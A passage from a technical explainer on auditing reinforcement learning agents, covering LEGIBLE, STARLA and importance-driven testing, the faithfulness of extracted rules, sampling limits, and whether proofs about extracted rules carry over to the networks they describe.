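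Each test used 250 episodes in Pac-Man and 100 in the driving tasks. For comparison, the researchers also enforced random rules that resembled the mined ones in length and type. Finally, they combined the groups of rules that had helped, keeping each one only if it raised the return further, and compared the result with agents trained for twice as many steps:

| Task | Random rules that revealed a weakness | LEGIBLE rules that revealed a weakness | Return of the agent alone | Return with combined rules | Return after twice the training |
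|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pac-Man, small | 1% | 13% | 1,023.6 | 1,268.9 | 1,018.4 |
| Small, no capsules | 3% | 11% | 450.6 | 635.7 | 447.9 |
| Medium | 4% | 8% | 1,339.6 | 1,601.1 | 1,371.4 |
| Medium, no capsules | 0% | 9% | 840.9 | 1,050.2 | 789.4 |
| Original size | 0% | 16% | 1,590.5 | 2,013.6 | 1,552.4 |
| Original size, no capsules | 3% | 14% | 784.8 | 1,194.8 | 796.4 |
| Highway | 14% | 5% | 41.7 | 110.4 | 68.9 |
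| Highway, fast version | 20% | 12% | 48.1 | 193.8 | 74.3 |
| Merging | 24% | 16% | 23.8 | 28.7 | 25.6 |
| Intersection | 0% | 12% | 11.5 | 12.7 | 11.7 |
| Roundabout | 6% | 11% | 361.0 | 777.2 | 499.0 |

The combined rules beat the longer training in every task. In Pac-Man, doubling the training hardly changed the return, so the agents had weaknesses that more of the same training would probably not have removed. In the two highway tasks and the roundabout, longer training raised the return by between 38% and 65%. These agents were still under-trained, so further training might have removed some of their weaknesses.

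The gain at the intersection was only 1.2, which could be due to chance. The standard errors of the two averages are 0.7 and 0.5, so the standard error of the difference is √(0.7² + 0.5²) ≈ 0.86, and the gain is only 1.4 times that. There were also few rules to work with, about 21 groups per agent compared with 85 to 122 in Pac-Man.

Random rules revealed more weaknesses than LEGIBLE in three of the driving tasks. Tappler and colleagues suggest that their relations may not fit these tasks well, or that the agents generalise well but have other faults. They still prefer related rules because these help explain a weakness, whereas a random rule that raises the return does little to show why it does so.

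Some of the weaknesses are probably false alarms. At the paper's significance threshold of 0.05, a rule that makes no difference will look helpful in 2.5% of tests, or 5% if the test is one-sided. The paper mentions no correction for testing about 100 groups of rules per agent, and the 5% found on the highway is hardly more than chance would produce. An auditor should retest every apparent improvement on new episodes.

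### A higher return is not a safer policy

LEGIBLE measures return, so any flaws in the reward also affect its results. Of the two invented cars from the beginning, the one that occasionally crashes has the higher average return. If a generalised rule makes the cautious car drive like the car that crashes, the return rises and LEGIBLE reports that the cautious car had a weakness. If a rule makes the dangerous car drive cautiously, the return falls and LEGIBLE doesn't report a weakness.

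Even a rule that prevents the crash without making performance worse elsewhere would probably go unnoticed. It would raise the average by 0.045, from 5.955 to 6, which is less than the standard error of about 0.063 over 100 episodes. For a safety audit, it would be better to count violations of a written constraint in step 4 and to start the test episodes in critical zones, where violations are more frequent.

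### When the symmetry is wrong

A relation that seems obvious can be false. Rotating an intersection by 90 degrees changes nothing if all four roads are equal, but it matters if one has priority. Mirroring the intersection puts traffic on the wrong side of the road. On a highway where the reward favours the right-hand lane, changing lanes to the left is not equivalent to changing to the right.

Transferring rules between vehicles can also go wrong. Suppose the observation lists vehicles by distance, and the agent has learned "IF vehicle 1 is far away THEN faster". This rule is reasonable because if the nearest vehicle is far away, all the others are too. The same rule for vehicle 10 would make the car accelerate whenever the tenth-nearest vehicle is far away, even if another vehicle is directly in front of the car.

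A false relation can hide a real weakness because LEGIBLE enforces each group of rules together. If three rules in a group help and the fourth causes collisions, the return may fall, making the whole group look useless. An auditor can test the rules one at a time, or check the relation directly by transforming a recorded state and comparing the network's actions in the original and transformed states. The direct check does not need a reward or a simulator, but if the actions do not match, it cannot show which is wrong.

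### STARLA: learning rules from failures

*A Search-Based Testing Approach for Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents*, published three years before LEGIBLE, describes STARLA, a testing method that needs no symmetries. The tester defines a failure, such as a collision, and a genetic algorithm searches for episodes that contain one. The algorithm starts with 1,500 random runs of the agent and gives priority to episodes with a low return, a high predicted risk of failure, or actions the agent chose with low certainty. It creates new episodes by joining the beginning of one to the end of another, or by slightly changing a state and letting the agent continue from there.

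Two episodes can be joined at states where the agent's Q-values are similar. STARLA divides each Q-value by a chosen number d, rounds up, and treats states with the same results as one *abstract state*. With d = 1, a state with Q-values of 3.1, 1.0 and 3.3 and a state with 3.9, 0.2 and 3.6 both become 4, 1 and 4. The abstraction also helps to predict failures. In Cart Pole, it reduced about 250,000 recorded states to 1,035, and a model given only the list of abstract states in an episode predicted failure with 97% accuracy.

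Joined episodes may be impossible, so STARLA checks the most promising ones at the end by running them. If the agent departs from the planned action, STARLA shows it the recorded state instead of the current one, and discards the episode if the agent still chooses a different action. The researchers justify this substitution on the grounds that the two states are similar and real sensors are noisy. An auditor should note which failures depended on the substitution.

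The researchers tested STARLA on two DQN agents. In Cart Pole, a failure meant that the cart left the track, and in Mountain Car, that the car went over the left edge. These are the average numbers of failures over 20 searches, compared with random testing on the same number of episodes:

| Task | Are the initial runs counted? | Episodes | Failures found by STARLA | Failures found by random testing |
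|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cart Pole | No | 5,441 | 2,367 | 1,789 |
| Cart Pole | Yes | 6,941 | 2,861 | 2,291 |
| Mountain Car | No | 2,948 | 466 | 390 |
| Mountain Car | Yes | 4,448 | 657 | 591 |

STARLA found between 11% and 32% more failures, but these agents failed so often that any method would have found many. The Cart Pole agent left the track in about a third of random episodes and kept the pole up for only 124 of 200 steps on average. The researchers expect far fewer failures in real agents, and the experiment does not show how well the search would find a fault that occurs once in 100,000 episodes.

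### From failures to rules

To describe the failures, the researchers fitted a decision tree to equal numbers of failed and harmless episodes. One rule for Cart Pole was

IF abstract states 12 and 23 occur AND abstract state 5 does not THEN the episode fails.

To interpret the state numbers, the researchers looked up the recorded states they refer to. In states 12 and 23, the cart is near the right-hand edge and the pole leans strongly to the right. The agent can keep the pole up only by pushing right, which takes the cart off the track. In state 5, the cart is further from the edge and the pole is almost upright, so the agent still has room to recover.

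A rule can also predict failures rather than actions, which are what the rules in a summary predict. An auditor can use a failure rule to choose which situations to investigate, but not to identify which earlier decision was wrong. The rule also does not account for the order in which the states occur.

In Cart Pole, the rules had a median precision of 98.75% (almost all the episodes they flagged had failed) and a median recall of 98.90% (they flagged almost all the failures). In Mountain Car, the figures were 96.25% and 93%. The precision figures depend on the equal mix of failed and harmless episodes. The Cart Pole figures imply that the rules flag about 1.25% of harmless episodes. If the agent fails only once in 200 episodes, then in 10,000 episodes the rules would flag about 49 of the 50 failures and about 125 harmless episodes, so only 28% of the flagged episodes would be failures. In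 addition, the failed episodes came from the search and the harmless ones from random runs, so the tree may partly have learned to tell the two sources apart.

The researchers consider the rules necessary for analyzing the risk of deploying an agent, but acknowledge that they are not sufficient. One reason is that the search deliberately collects failures, so its results do not show how often the agent would fail in service.

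Like VIPER's weights, STARLA's state abstraction depends on the agent's own Q-values. If those values don't reflect a danger, STARLA may put a dangerous state and a safe one, such as an open road, in the same abstract state, and no rule could separate them.

### What followed STARLA

In *SMARLA*, part of the same group (Zolfagharian, Abdellatif and colleagues, 2023) later presented a monitor for deployed agents. They argue that testing before deployment is not guaranteed to uncover every unusual case. The monitor uses the agent's Q-values to estimate the risk of a violation at every step. On three standard tasks, it could predict violations about halfway through an episode, which may leave time to brake or hand over control to a human driver.

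Pranger, Chockler and colleagues (2024), in *Test Where Decisions Matter*, address a different problem, which states to test. Their *importance-driven testing* needs a model of the environment that gives the probability of each next state. For every state, the method calculates the highest and lowest probability of staying safe that any policy could achieve. A state is important if the choice of action greatly changes the highest probability. If the car can still stay safe with probability 0.999 after braking but only 0.6 after accelerating, the importance is 0.399. Importance is calculated from the model, so errors in the agent's Q-values do not affect it.

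The method queries the policy in the most important states, removes from the model the actions the policy did not choose, and recalculates the lowest and highest probabilities. These move closer together as more choices become fixed. If the lowest probability is above the required level, the state is safe whatever the policy does in the states not yet tested. If the highest is below that level, the state is unsafe.

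In a grid with lava and slippery tiles, 33 queries were enough to classify a DQN agent's policy in all 196 states, 145 as safe and 51 as unsafe. The agent had always started from the same place in training. A second agent, trained from random starting points, was safe in every state where safety was possible. In a drone simulation with 25,517 states, the method found that the policy for the strongest wind setting was unsafe in 775 states where it could have been safe.

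For a skiing game with about 2.2 million states, the researchers grouped similar states and tested only 20% of each group. They counted a whole group as unsafe if any test failed, and as safe if none did. This method needed up to five times fewer tests, but it can miss faults. If a group of 25 states contains a single dangerous one, testing five of them misses it 80% of the time.

The result is a map of unsafe states rather than a set of rules. An auditor could get a readable description of these states by fitting a decision tree to the map, using predicates such as "inside the intersection".

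### What each method can find

| Method | What the auditor must supply | What it can find that the others may miss | Typical blind spot |
|---|---|---|---|
| LEGIBLE | Simulator, reward, symmetries | Inconsistent decisions that cause no failure, together with a better action | An agent that is wrong in every direction |
| STARLA | Simulator, Q-values, definition of failure | Failures that follow no symmetry | Rare failures, and which decision caused them |
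| Importance-driven testing | Model with probabilities, safety requirement | Unsafe decisions in states that normal runs never reach | Anything missing from the model |

Suppose the car brakes for vehicles from the left but slows only late for those from the right, and has not yet crashed. STARLA has no failures to learn from, but LEGIBLE can generalise the braking rule to vehicles from the right. If the car instead accelerates towards vehicles from both sides, STARLA will find collisions, while LEGIBLE has no good rule to generalise.

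Neither method can find a fault in a situation that never occurs in its episodes. If the simulator never generates a cyclist, no search will produce a collision with one. LEGIBLE can create a rule for a situation that was missing from the log, but the rule has no effect unless that situation occurs in the test episodes.

### Using extracted rules as guardrails

If enforcing a rule improves the agent, developers may want to keep enforcing it. LEGIBLE's combined rules already work this way, and Lopez-Miguel and colleagues list building rules into the policy as future work. The STARLA paper suggests monitoring for the abstract states that lead to failures and blocking certain actions in them.

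An extracted rule describes what the agent does, whether or not it should, so enforcing or generalising the rule can make the policy worse. In the constructed example, one rule of the early checkpoint had the car accelerate towards vehicles crossing ahead. If the car does this in 90% of cases and brakes in the rest, enforcing the rule would make it accelerate every time. Generalising the rule would make it accelerate towards vehicles from every side. Enforcing a sensible rule can also cause harm. A rule to brake for every vehicle crossing nearby would stop the car even when it is already moving through the intersection and may need to get out of the way.

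Liu required agents to follow their own extracted rules during training, so whenever a rule applied, the agent could take only the action specified by that rule. The results for Cart Pole varied widely among the eight agents. Three that had scored the maximum of 500 without the rules fell to 182.3, 96.1 and 161.2, while three weaker ones rose from 131.0 to 293.5, from 130.2 to 387.2 and from 153.75 to 500. Part of this pattern could be chance, since an agent with a perfect score cannot improve.

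Liu identifies two mechanisms that interfere with learning. First, the training algorithm learns by adjusting the probability of the action taken, but an action that a rule forces already has probability 1, so the agent learns nothing from that step. This affected between 37% and 74% of training steps. Second, the new rules came from behaviour that the old rules had forced, so each rule helped produce the behaviour that supported it. Coverage rose from 48% to 76% on average, while agreement between the rules and the agent in the covered states fell from 89% to 68%. Liu concludes that extracted rules should never feed back into training.

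Rules from outside the agent avoid this circularity. Nikonova, Xue and Renz (2022), in *Don't do it*, mostly wrote their safety rules by hand, for example that the agent must not move up if a car is close above it. Their program replaced any forbidden action with a random permitted one. In five games, this made training safer and faster and improved the agents' performance.

An auditor should therefore approve an extracted rule as a guardrail only if it also follows from a written safety constraint. The guardrail needs a defined fallback as well. When LEGIBLE's negative rules block every action, the agent takes a random one, which would be unacceptable in the middle of an intersection. Adding guardrails also creates a new policy that will reach states the original agent did not, so the auditor has to extract rules from the combined system and test it again.

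## How faithfully the rules describe the policy

An auditor who reads extracted rules or designs tests from them relies on the rules matching the network. Researchers measure this match in several ways, and a summary can score very well on one measure and badly on another.

### Five measures

- *Action agreement*, as before, is how often the rules predict the policy's action. A state without a rule counts as a miss, unless the summary has a default action.
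- *Coverage* is how often any rule applies, right or wrong.
- The *F1-score* of an action combines precision (how many of the rules' predictions of that action are right) with recall (how many of the policy's uses of it the rules predict). It equals 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall).
- *Surrogate return* is the average return the rules earn when they drive the car themselves.
- *Critical-state agreement* is action agreement counted only in critical states.

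The last measure needs a definition of "critical". *Explainably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) classifies states by the risk of a later safety violation. A state is safe if every action carries a low risk, critical if only some actions carry too high a risk, and dangerous if all of them do. Calculating this risk requires a model of the environment. Without one, an auditor can approximate critical states with predicates, such as "inside the intersection with a vehicle crossing within 20 metres".

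These invented summaries of the car at the intersection show how far the measures can diverge:

| Summary | High | Low |
|---|---|---|
| A single rule that always predicts "faster", for a car that accelerates in 60% of states | Coverage: 100% | Agreement: 60% |
| A single rule that applies in 5% of states and is always right there | Agreement where a rule applies: 100% | Coverage: 5% |
| Rules that never predict "slower" but are otherwise right, for a car that brakes in 4% of states | Agreement: 96% | F1 for "slower": 0 |
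| Rules that miss the one decisive braking in each episode of 13 decisions | Agreement: 92% | Surrogate return: a crash in every episode |
| Rules that predict "idle" when the car is standing still, for a car that chooses "slower" there and stands still half the time | Surrogate return: the same as the car's | Agreement: 50% |

The fourth case resembles the Cart Pole rules that matched 73% of the agent's actions but earned only 17% of the reference score. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Physics-Aware Policy Distillation* (2026) gives a related example, in which a decision tree imitates a network that balances a pole with finely graded forces. On recorded states, the tree follows the network's output in steps. When the tree controls the pole, it switches rapidly between strong pushes in opposite directions, and the pole swings between two angles instead of standing almost upright.

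A surrogate can also earn a high return and still describe the policy poorly, as with the regression that earned twice as much as the Lunar Lander network it described. *Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning* (2026) compared trees of up to 1,024 leaves with the networks they imitate. Most trees earned about the same return as their network, but those for two simulated running robots earned much less, and the one for Lunar Lander earned much more. The paper suggests that the Lunar Lander network was overfitted and that the simpler tree generalised better, in which case the tree leaves out whatever made the network land badly.

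### 99.4% overall and 40% in the critical zone

Suppose a log holds 10,000 decisions, 100 of them in the critical zone. The rules predict "slower" throughout the zone, but the car accelerates in 60 of those 100 cases. The rules predict every decision outside the zone correctly.

| | Decisions | Car chose slower | Car chose idle | Car chose faster | Rules correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outside the zone | 9,900 | 1,900 | 2,000 | 6,000 | 9,900 |
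| In the zone | 100 | 40 | 0 | 60 | 40 |

Agreement is 9,940 ÷ 10,000 = 99.4% overall but 40% in the zone. Coverage is 100%. Despite the fault, the F1-score is 99.5% for "faster" (precision 100%, recall 6,000 ÷ 6,060 = 99.0%) and 98.5% for "slower". An auditor with these figures would probably believe the rule that the car brakes for crossing vehicles.

Overall agreement is an average of the agreement in each zone, weighted by the zone's share of the decisions:

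0.99 × 100% + 0.01 × 40% = 99.4%

Burger (2026), in *Target-Model Skill in Explainable AI*, sets out the same decomposition for models that explain a classifier around one chosen input. In an experiment with 50 such inputs, the mean squared difference between the explaining model's probabilities and the classifier's was 0.0536 over the whole neighbourhood but 0.1094 close to the input, the region the explanation was meant to describe.

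Burger also compares the explanation with a constant prediction:

skill = 1 − (error of the explanation ÷ error of the constant)

A skill of 1 means a perfect match, and 0 means no better than the constant. In Burger's experiment the average skill was 0.742 overall and 0.258 near the input. The formula also works for counted mistakes. Always predicting "faster" for the car would be wrong in 3,940 of the 10,000 decisions, so the rules have a skill of 1 − 60 ÷ 3,940 = 0.985. In the zone the same prediction would be wrong in only 40 decisions, so the rules' skill there is 1 − 60 ÷ 40 = −0.5, which is worse than the constant.

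An audit should report agreement separately for each zone, along with the number of decisions behind each figure. If the rules match the policy on 40 of 100 independent decisions in a zone, the 95% interval for agreement there runs from about 30% to 50%, which is precise enough to reject the summary.

An error count by zone can still mislead if it ignores how often the agents are in each zone. *Formal Verification of Learned Multi-Agent Communication Policies via Decision Tree Distillation* (Farooq and Iqbal, 2026) describes decision trees extracted from networks that steer a team of simulated drones on a 20-by-20 grid. The trees agreed with the networks in 97.9% of states. Of the disagreements, 68% occurred in crowded regions and 7% where another drone was within two cells. That 7% is about 0.15% of all states. If drones come that close in 10% of states, the trees are wrong in about 1.5%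 of those close encounters, but the error rate rises to about 15% if drones come that close in only 1% of states.

Larger trees agree with the policy more often but are harder to read. Farooq and Iqbal's trees agreed with it in 91.2% of states with ten levels of questions and 97.9% with fifteen, when each tree had about 1,800 leaves. With twenty levels, each had about 4,200 leaves and agreement was 98.3%.

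Reporting by zone also depends on which zones the auditor chooses. If the car makes errors only when leaving a car park and nobody has defined car parks as a zone, those errors are still lost in the average.

### What 100 clean visits allow

The auditor can bypass the rules and check the network's own choices in the zone. Suppose a different car visits the zone 100 times and never speeds up. If it speeds up with probability p on each visit, and the visits are independent, the chance of seeing no speed-up is (1 − p)^100. Setting this to 5% gives the upper limit at 95% confidence:

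p = 1 − 0.05^(1/100) ≈ 2.95%

A car that speeds up on about 3% of visits would therefore pass this test one time in twenty. For a test that requires n clean visits, the rate of speeding up that would pass equally often is about 3 ÷ n, which gives 1% for 300 visits and 0.1% for 3,000.

A rate of 3% is high enough to matter. If the zone accounts for 1% of decisions, that rate means 3 speed-ups per 10,000 decisions, or about one in every 250 episodes of 13 decisions. For comparison, the hypothetical car from the beginning, which nobody should approve, crashes in one of every 200 episodes.

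Medicine has the same difficulty with side effects that no trial participant has suffered. According to *Confidence intervals for maximum unseen probabilities, with application to sequential sampling design* (2026), Hanley and Lippman-Hand stressed in 1983 that seeing no events does not show that the risk is zero. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* describes how drug-safety specialists use the 3 ÷ n rule, including for subgroups by age or sex, where n is the size of the subgroup. Likewise, an auditor can't lower the limit for the intersection by adding thousands of clean decisions on an open road.

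If the car does speed up once in the 100 visits, the limit rises to about 4.7%, by the exact binomial formula that *False Sense of Safety in Selective Signal Classification* (2026) uses for error counts. Checking many zones also weakens the result. With 20 zones, each with its own 95% limit, the chance that at least one true rate lies above its limit can be as high as 64% if the checks are independent. To hold that chance to 5%, the auditor needs 99.75% confidence in each zone, which raises the limit to about 5.8% for a zone where the car never speeds up in 100 visits.

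If the zone makes up 1% of decisions in ordinary driving, collecting 3,000 visits would take about 300,000 decisions. *Targeted sampling* avoids this by starting the simulation in or just before the zone. *DEPLOY-RL* (Jang, Baek and colleagues, 2026) refines this approach for industrial controllers by concentrating tests on the boundary between conditions where the controller works and those where it fails. This made sampling about twice as efficient in simulations of a paper mill and a chemical plant. The procedure can also abstain instead of approving or rejecting a controller, and its false-go rate, which measures wrong approvals, was 4.4%.

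The auditor still has to decide where to sample. Choosing states by the agent's own value estimates has the same flaw as VIPER's weights, which are low where the agent has not learned a danger. In *AIRS*, Yu, Guo and colleagues tested four applications, including autonomous driving, and also found that value estimates did not reliably identify the steps that decided an episode's outcome. It is safer to choose states using a written definition of the zone or a model of the environment like the one Pranger and colleagues used.

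Artificial starting states can also be impossible. Burger added random noise to census records, a common way to generate test inputs, and about 73% of the results broke physical constraints, for example by including negative amounts. Noise that preserved the correlations between features did no better. An auditor who moves vehicles at random may place two in the same spot, and the network's response to that state is of little use. Even when all the states are possible, the failure rate among them is not the failure rate in service, because the auditor chose how often each state occurs.

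### Why decisions in one episode are not independent

The 3% limit assumed 100 independent visits, but 100 recorded decisions in the zone usually provide less evidence than that. Suppose they come from 20 episodes, with five consecutive decisions in each. Within an episode, the car faces the same vehicles from one second to the next. If it brakes at the first decision, it is also slower at the second, which makes another "slower" more likely. The later decisions in each episode therefore add little evidence to the first.

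Statisticians correct for this with the *design effect*, 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the average number of decisions per episode and ρ is the correlation between them. Dividing the number of decisions by the design effect gives the approximate equivalent number of independent decisions. *Model validation in machine learning* (2026) gives an example with 600 records in groups of 20 and a correlation of 0.6. The design effect is 1 + 19 × 0.6 = 12.4, so the 600 records are equivalent to about 48 independent ones.

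With the same correlation, the car's 100 decisions have a design effect of 1 + 4 × 0.6 = 3.4, so they provide about as much information as 29 independent decisions. The upper limit rises from 3% to almost 10%. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) explains why clustering raises the limit in tests of language models. At a given failure rate, a test is more likely to find no failures if they are clustered, because a small sample can easily miss every cluster.

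The auditor rarely knows ρ and cannot estimate it from a log with no speed-ups, because nothing in the log varies. The cautious choice is to count each episode once. The 20 episodes are then consistent with a speed-up in the zone in up to 14% of episodes. To get an interval around agreement, the auditor can resample whole episodes instead of single decisions and see how much agreement varies.

Separate episodes are not always independent. If the simulator has ten traffic patterns and the policy has no randomness, running each pattern 100 times may produce only ten distinct results.

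### Liu's six tests of auditability

The most direct evidence that one good score does not vouch for another comes from Liu's study of September 2026. Liu divides auditability into six properties and measures each separately. (Liu calls them predicates, but they are properties of an audit and not the statements about states from which rules are built.)

| Property | What Liu measured | Result | What it does not establish |
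|---|---|---|---|
| Trace integrity | Whether the log is unaltered and the simulator reproduces every recorded step | Passed in all runs | Why the agent acted as it did |
| Lossless coding | Whether a compressed log can restore the original exactly | Passed, though the files were larger than with ordinary compression | An explanation of the policy |
| Rule coverage | How many new states the rules apply to | About 48% of steps for a single Cart Pole agent's rules | That the rules or the policy are correct |
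| Behavioural agreement | How often two agents choose the same action in new states | 51.4% on Cart Pole | That the agents share a common strategy |
| Composition quality | The return of a policy that combines the rules of all eight agents | 206 on Cart Pole, where four agents score 500 alone | That this is the best way to combine them |
| Value-model reliability | Whether separately fitted estimates of return are accurate | Failed on both tasks | That value estimates can be used to combine agents |

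Liu trained eight agents on Acrobot in addition to the eight Cart Pole agents described earlier. To make their rules comparable, Liu divided each measurement into four levels, with cut points taken from random behaviour, and used the same levels for every agent. Cart Pole has four measurements, which gives 4⁴ = 256 possible descriptions, and Acrobot has six, which gives 4⁶ = 4,096. A description became a rule if the log contained one action at least eight times under that description and that action made up at least 70% of the choices.

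On Cart Pole, the rule sets had an average overlap of 0.56, but one pair of agents chose the same action in only 51.4% of new states. That pair's rule sets had an overlap of 0.58 and gave the same action for all 77 descriptions they shared. Liu tested the pair in 10,000 states, half from each agent's own episodes. Always guessing the more common action in each half would have been right in 51.3% of states.

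In its own 5,000 states, each agent pushed left about half the time and right about half the time. In the first agent's states, the second always pushed right, and in the second agent's states, the first pushed left in all but six. The agents therefore agreed in about half the states, which does not mean that they acted at random. They may balance the pole around slightly different positions, so that each would always push back from the other's.

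The figure compares two networks and does not measure how well rules describe the network they came from. Liu's rules correctly predicted the network's decision in about 89% of the states they covered. They covered only 48% of states, so they predicted roughly 42% of all decisions correctly.

The agreement between the rules was partly an artefact. When two Cart Pole agents both had a rule for the same description, the rules gave the same action 99.9% of the time on average, compared with just 45% on Acrobot. Liu attributes the high Cart Pole figure to the four coarse levels. If two agents each push left in 75% of the states under one description, both get the rule "push left", so their rules match. But if their exceptions fall in different states, the agents choose the same action in only half of the states.

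The rules came from logs of the whole training run, so they describe a policy that was still changing, whereas the behaviour test used the finished agents. This may also explain part of the gap.

On Acrobot, the combined policy mentioned earlier followed whichever applicable rule had been most consistent in the log, and at first did worse than a random choice among the rules. The log and the test had used the agents in different modes. In training they sampled their actions, but in the tests they were *greedy*, meaning that they always took the most probable action. The returns show how much this mattered:

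| Rules learned from | Return when following the most consistent rule | Return when picking a rule at random |
|---|---|---|
| Sampled actions | −443 | −187 |
| Greedy actions | −142 | −234 |

The two sets of rules covered almost the same share of states, so coverage does not explain the difference. Consistency in a sampled log partly reflects how randomly the agent acted in each state, which no longer matters once it acts greedily. However, the return on Cart Pole fell slightly with the change, from 206 to 191. To describe the delivered policy, an auditor should still record it in the mode in which it will run.

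Liu acknowledges the study's limits. It covers two small tasks, with eight seeds for each, and uses one discretisation, with no test of finer levels. It has a single author and used one hardware and software set-up. Liu wrote down the predictions before the results but did not register them. The figure of 51.4% shows that similar rules can accompany very different behaviour, but it comes from a single pair of agents, so it does not show how often this happens.

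### The same policy, different rules

Extraction can also give different rules for the same network. Zhou, Zhou and Hooker examined why this happens with decision trees. A tree learner picks the best question at each step, and often two questions are almost equally good. Small differences in the sample then determine which one it picks, and a different choice near the top of the tree changes everything below it.

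In *Approximation Trees*, Zhou, Zhou and Hooker (2018) trained one random forest and extracted a tree from it 100 times, with new samples each time. For each question in the tree, their method drew samples until it could distinguish the best candidate from the others, up to a maximum. All 100 trees had the same structure only when that maximum was one million samples per question. Yet the trees agreed with the forest in about 95% of cases on average, and raising the maximum from 10,000 to one million barely improved this. High agreement is therefore not evidence that a second extraction would produce a tree with the same structure.

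The required sample grows quickly because random error shrinks only with the square root of the sample size. Suppose that, after 10,000 samples, there is a 20% chance that a new sample would favour the other question. Getting this down to 5% takes

10,000 × (1.645 ÷ 0.842)² ≈ 38,000

samples, where 1.645 and 0.842 are the values that a standard normal variable exceeds with probability 5% and 20%. If two questions are twice as close in quality, the learner needs four times as many samples to separate them.

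Some rule learners produce different rules even from identical data because they use random numbers. *SIRUS* (2019) shows that two of them, RuleFit and Node harvest, produced long lists of rules that changed from run to run. The paper's own algorithm returned the same six rules each time and predicted equally well. The variation can be larger when a language model writes the rules. In *How to train your model organism* (2026), researchers trained models to follow a known decision rule and had an automated tool try to recover it. All five runs were correct for a rule with one question, but nearly every run gave a different rule when the true one had three levels of questions, with accuracies from 0.47 to 0.87.

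None of these tests used a reinforcement learning policy, but the same problem could easily arise with the car. One extraction might give "IF a crossing vehicle is within 20 metres THEN slower" and another "IF a crossing vehicle will arrive within three seconds THEN slower". Both could match 97% of the log, because nearby vehicles usually arrive soon. They differ for a fast vehicle 40 metres away, which may be the case the auditor cares about most.

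An auditor can repeat the extraction, for example 100 times, on random selections of whole episodes and with different rule learners, and report how often each rule appears. Where the summaries predict different actions, the auditor can query the network directly. However, repetition cannot reveal an error that all the summaries share. If all 100 omit a rare but dangerous action, the result will look stable despite the omission.

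### When conditions in service differ from the audit

A measured agreement applies to the mix of situations in the audit. Suppose the car with 99.4% agreement moves to a busier town, where the critical zone accounts for 20% of decisions instead of 1%. Even if nothing else changes, agreement drops to

0.8 × 100% + 0.2 × 40% = 88%

An auditor who has reported agreement by zone can make this calculation in advance for any expected mix of traffic. It assumes that agreement within each zone stays the same, which may not hold if vehicles in the new town also drive faster.

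Little published work appears to measure how well extracted rules match a reinforcement learning policy outside the conditions of the audit. Liu's two Cart Pole agents give some indication of how much an agent's behaviour can change outside those conditions. The first agent pushed left and right almost equally often in its own states but pushed left 4,994 times out of 5,000 in the other agent's states. A summary of the first agent's behaviour in its own states would have given a reader little reason to expect this. Farooq and Iqbal warn that their results apply to drones that start at random positions. Drones that start in a cluster or near the edge of the grid could have a different safety record. Their software can repeat the analysis for other starting positions, and they also recommend monitoring the drones after deployment.

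Behaviour with a rare trigger is even harder to detect. For example, the car might speed up whenever it sees a certain roadworks sign, which appears in one episode out of 10,000. An audit of 300 episodes has a 3% chance of including the sign. With 10,000 episodes the chance is 63%, but the sign would contribute only a few records, and most rule learners would discard them. The auditor can instead add the sign to recorded states and see whether the network's action changes. This takes little effort and needs no rules, but it only tests triggers that somebody has thought of.

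Some shifts can be detected after deployment. *Context-Adaptive Inference* (2026) notes that a single simple model of a complex one can smooth away distinct patterns of behaviour, and advises flagging the regions where the simple model is unreliable. The car's operator could record every state whose description never occurred in the audit, or that falls in a region where the rules and the policy had low agreement, and send it back for checking. These flags depend on the same predicates as the rules, so if no predicate describes the road surface, they cannot distinguish a wet road from a dry one.

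## Proofs about the rules and proofs about the network

Agreement rates are estimates from samples. A short rule list or a small tree is simple enough for a program to check in every possible state, so an auditor might try to prove that the rules are safe and carry the result over to the network. The argument would be:

1. An agent that follows the rules never violates the safety property.
2. The rules describe the network.
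3. Therefore, the network never violates the safety property.

In the lava grid that McCarthy and colleagues studied, the first premise is easy to prove. The agent can enter lava only by stepping forward, and the extracted rules have it turn whenever lava is ahead, so an agent that followed them would never die. But the network sometimes steps into the lava.

The conclusion would follow if the network chose the same action as the rules in every state that an agent following the rules can reach, because both would then pass through the same states. If they sometimes differ, the network's action may itself be the violation, as with the lava, or it may be harmless but lead to a state the proof does not cover. Suppose the car would wait at the edge of the intersection under the rules, but the network lets it roll slowly forward. Nothing has gone wrong yet, but the car is now in a position it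 would never have reached under the rules, and the network may accelerate from there. Perfect agreement on a log does not remove this risk, because the log may not contain every state that matters.

An auditor can repair the argument by deploying the rules instead of the network, which makes the second premise unnecessary, or by limiting the harm that disagreements between the two can cause.

### Bounding the gap

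Let ε be the share of decisions on which the rules and the network differ, and H the number of decisions in an episode. Until the first disagreement, both behave identically, and the chance of any disagreement in an episode is at most H × ε. Therefore

P(network violates the property) ≤ P(rules violate it) + H × ε

For the invented car with 99.4% agreement and 13 decisions per episode, the last term is 13 × 0.006 = 7.8%. Even if the rules provably never crash the car, the network could crash it in up to 7.8% of episodes. Counting only episodes that contain a disagreement gives a tighter limit when disagreements cluster. If the 60 disagreements in that log of about 770 episodes fall in just 20 episodes, the limit is 20 ÷ 770 ≈ 2.6%, before allowing for sampling error.

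Farooq and Iqbal state the same bound for their simulated drones and call it vacuous. With 97.9% agreement and 200 decisions, the bound on the probability of a collision is 4.2, but no probability can exceed 1. Their trees have a calculated collision probability of 0.3%, so to keep the bound within the 1% safety limit, ε would have to be at most 0.007 ÷ 200 = 0.000035. By the 3 ÷ n rule, an auditor would need about 86,000 independent decisions with no disagreements to show that ε is this small.

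The researchers therefore used simulation for the step from trees to networks. A program called PRISM calculated probabilities for the trees, and the researchers ran the networks for 10,000 episodes:

| Property | Requirement | Trees, calculated | Networks, simulated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collision | At most 1% | 0.3% | 0.2% |
| Boundary violation | At most 5% | 2.1% | 1.8% |
| Minimum distance always kept | At least 95% | 97.2% | 97.8% |
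| All three targets captured | At least 50% | 43.8% | 48.2% |

The safety figures are close. But about 20 collisions in 10,000 episodes would be good evidence of a collision rate below 1% even without the trees, so the proof adds little to what the simulation shows about the networks.

The calculated figures are not strict limits for the trees either. PRISM examined two drones at a time, with a statistical model standing in for the others. For seven drones, adding up the 21 pairs gave a collision probability of 0.41%. Farooq and Iqbal estimate that each pair could be off by 0.08 percentage points and write that the total would still be well below 1%. That is a mistake, because an error of that size in all 21 pairs would add 1.68 points and bring the total to about 2.1%.

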